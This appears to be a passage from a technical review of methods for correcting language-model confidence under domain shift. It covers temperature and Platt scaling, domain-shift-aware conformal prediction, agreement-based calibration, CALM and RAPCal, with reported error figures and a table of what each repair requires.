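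Much of the gain from using temperatures fitted on another domain may come from discarding bad confidence rather than repairing it. A very high temperature pushes every confidence towards 50%, and a judge that always stated 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. Platt scaling probably transferred worse because $b$ is fitted to the old task's accuracy and then applied to the new task.

Corrections fitted to another task also helped less when the original confidence was better. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted to another task did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 answers from the new task lowered the score by 0.052. Each task had only 40 questions, so results for single transfers are noisy.

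#### Why ungraded questions are not enough

Collecting questions from the new domain is much easier than grading answers to them, but Afrin and Shihab prove that ungraded questions cannot guarantee a repair without further assumptions. For example, a model could be equally confident in two fields whose questions look identical, yet be right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the questions has to give both fields the same corrected confidence, which will be at least 25 points off in one of them.

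The usual extra assumption is that the model is equally likely to answer a question with given content correctly in either domain, so only the mix of questions changes. One can then give more weight to graded questions that resemble the new ones. This lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in a simulation that Afrin and Shihab built to satisfy the assumption. It changed nothing on the real tasks, because a classifier could tell the old and new questions apart almost perfectly from their wording, which left no similar questions to give more weight to.

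### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence. The set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The literature calls this rate coverage, but it has nothing to do with the share of questions a selective system answers, so "set coverage" is a clearer name. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure has three steps:

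1. Take $n$ graded calibration questions and score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $q$. Here $\alpha$ is the failure rate one will accept. With 99 questions and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new question, return every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at most $q$.

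If $q$ is 0.8, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. For a question whose options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one pool of questions satisfy this. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The model need not be calibrated or even accurate, though a poor model needs larger sets.

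Under a domain shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If the model gives the right option a probability below the 0.2 cutoff on 30% of questions in a new field, the prediction sets there contain the right option only 70% of the time, whatever their coverage was on the calibration questions. Thresholds for selective answering have the same weakness, and changing the prompt can be enough to make them fail. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold let through too many errors. Recalibrating it cut the share of questions answered from 67.4% to 36.0%. Switching to formal wording had almost no effect.

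#### Reweighting by similarity

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to restore set coverage with a batch of ungraded questions from the new domain. Their method, DS-CP, converts all the questions to embeddings and trains a classifier to tell new questions from calibration questions. Each calibration question gets a weight $w_i$, which is higher the more it looks like a new one. The threshold is then the 90% point of the weighted scores, where score $i$ counts for

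$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j+\lambda}.$$

The remaining share, $\lambda/(\sum_j w_j+\lambda)$, goes to an imaginary question with an infinite score, which makes the method more cautious. By default, $\lambda$ is the largest weight. If all the weights are 1, the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

In the example with 99 questions, nine scores lie above the threshold of 0.8, and together with the imaginary question they make up 10% of the total. Suppose those nine questions look typical of the new field, so they and the imaginary question get a weight of 3 while the other 90 keep a weight of 1. The share above 0.8 then rises to 30/120, or 25%, so the threshold has to rise and the sets get larger.

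Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on MMLU questions with six options. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models had median coverage below it. DS-CP raised median coverage for every model and made large shortfalls less common, with modestly larger prediction sets. Coverage improved most where it had been lowest with ordinary conformal prediction.

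DS-CP's guarantee is weaker than the original one. The guaranteed coverage is 90% minus a term that grows with the difference between the score distributions of calibration and test questions, and measuring that term would require the right answers to the test questions. The term is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar scores. That is doubtful for unfamiliar questions, because a question about a rare disease can closely resemble one about a common disease even if the model has learned only about the common one.

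#### Unknown mixtures

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) consider a milder problem in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, where the calibration data covers every domain but the proportions change at test time. Suppose one threshold produces prediction sets that contain the correct answer for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones. Coverage is then 90% on an equal mixture, but falls to 83.6% when there are nine hard questions for every easy one.

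If the calibration questions have domain labels, a classifier can estimate which domains the new questions come from and weight the calibration scores to match. Wang and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee if the classifier's estimated proportions are right on average in every possible mixture. Another version needs no domain labels. For each new question, it keeps only the most similar calibration questions and weights them by similarity, but this version has no proven guarantee.

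They tested the second version on Llama 3 8B with varying mixtures of TriviaQA and GSM8K, aiming to flag a chosen share of the model's wrong answers. Both the ordinary and the adapted method came close to the target on average, but the ordinary method's results varied more between mixtures. The share of wrong answers flagged does not measure false alarms, since a system that flagged every answer would catch all the errors. They measured set coverage only on images, where the adapted methods stayed near a 95% target. Neither test included a domain that was missing from the calibration data.

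### Using agreement in place of grades

A model's consistency across samples can be used in place of graded answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) samples two answers to each ungraded calibration question and records whether they match. A single pair is weak evidence, so the method combines pairs from many questions. If about 70% of pairs match when the model's token probability is around 0.9, then 0.9 should become 0.7. Isotonic regression learns this mapping as a step function that never decreases. After that, the system needs only one answer per question.

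The method can correct token probabilities directly, or first train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict agreement and then correct the probe's score. Zollo and colleagues tested both versions on up to nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives average ECE. "Same" means the calibration questions came from the test dataset, and "other" means they came from another dataset of the same type or another group of languages.

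| Questions | Token probability, uncorrected | Token probability, same | Token probability, other | Probe, same | Probe, other | Agreement of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.101 | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Question answering | 0.290 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Mathematics, other languages | 0.135 | – | 0.081 | – | 0.076 | 0.045 |

Corrected token probabilities did best or nearly best on familiar data, but their performance dropped more than the probe's when the data shifted. In mathematics, a correction learned on one dataset left calibration on the other worse than it was without correction, and the probe barely improved on uncorrected token probabilities. These shifts are fairly mild, such as from one set of trivia questions to another.

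Zollo and colleagues prove that, as calibration data grows, the corrected confidence approaches the rate at which the model's answers agree with each other, but the proof does not apply under distribution shift. Even without a shift, the method will learn to assign high confidence to wrong answers that the model repeats.

The base model is another source of confidence that needs no grades, since post-training usually causes the damage to calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits a temperature on questions where the base and post-trained models agree. *BaseCal* (2026) maps the post-trained model's hidden states back to those of the base model and computes confidence from them. It reports an ECE that is on average 42.9% lower than that of the best earlier methods that use no grades. However, Zollo and colleagues found that confidence from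 base models was poorly calibrated for their reasoning models.

### Changing the model instead of the number

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a fixed model may have no temperature that suits every domain, so they finetune the model until one adjustment works more widely. Their method, CALM, gives every token $y$ its own temperature $\tau_y$ and offset $l_y$. With $z_y$ for the model's score for that token, its probability becomes

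$$p_y=\frac{\exp(z_y/\tau_y+l_y)}{\sum_i\exp(z_i/\tau_i+l_i)}.$$

Training alternates between keeping the model accurate on graded examples and choosing temperatures and offsets that spread the probabilities out as much as possible on held-out questions.

The table gives ECE on a mixture of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU and medical questions. "Other" means training and fitting used Alpaca, a general instruction-response dataset, and "same" means they used the multiple-choice questions.

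| Model | No correction | Temperature, other | CALM, other | Temperature, same | CALM, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

When Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, CALM lowered average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. With data from another domain, CALM did better than temperature scaling on three of the four models, and temperature scaling left two models worse than they were without correction. Temperature scaling did better on all four when the data came from the same domain.

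CALM can also reduce accuracy. After training on Alpaca, Mistral's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. CALM suits models that are overconfident in the new domain, because its calibration objective only pushes confidence down. Jin and colleagues chose four such models, so the results don't show what would happen to an underconfident one.

### When there is no ranking to preserve

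*Rank-Preserving Calibration of LLMs Under Model and Distribution Shifts* (She et al., 2026) describes RAPCal, a method based on the observation that the order of a model's confidences changes less under a shift than their level does. RAPCal uses this order to create pseudo-labels, which are estimated labels used in place of real grades, and calibrates on those.

The method needs a useful confidence ranking to start from, and Qwen2.5 didn't have one on MedXpertQA. She and colleagues based the corrections that failed there on DS-CP and RAPCal, but did not test the original methods. Their classifier easily recognized that the specialist questions came from a new domain, but this didn't help predict which ones the model would get right. On the MMLU-Pro medical questions, where the ranking was already good, reweighting by domain lowered AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160.

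Conformal prediction can still reach its target coverage when a model does no better than chance, but only with prediction sets that are nearly useless. On a question with ten options, for example, the set would need to include nine of them to reach 90% coverage.

### What each repair requires

| Repair | Needed from the new domain | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed temperature or Platt scaling | Nothing | A confidence score |
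| Temperature or Platt scaling fitted in the new domain | Graded answers | A confidence score |
| DS-CP | A batch of ungraded questions | Option probabilities, or another score for each answer |
| Wang and colleagues' similarity weighting | Only the question itself, but the calibration data must already cover its domain | A confidence score |
| Binary agreement | Ungraded questions, with two answers to each; nothing if borrowed | Token probabilities or hidden states; a third version needs only text |
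| *BaseCal* | No grades | Hidden states and the base model |
| CALM | Nothing | Weights, for finetuning |
| RAPCal | Probably ungraded questions | A confidence score |
| Agreement between many samples | Nothing | Text only |

CALIBER also needs access to the model's weights, but it needs no data from the new domain. *BUDDY* combines a large graded dataset with a small one from the new domain, and assumes that the two cover the same task and partly overlap.

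For someone who can recognize a right answer, grading a few answers is often the easiest option. If a model's true accuracy in a field is 15%, a sample of 16 graded answers estimates it with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 100 with about 4. Either sample would show that a stated confidence of 80% is far too high, which none of the methods that use only ungraded questions can guarantee.
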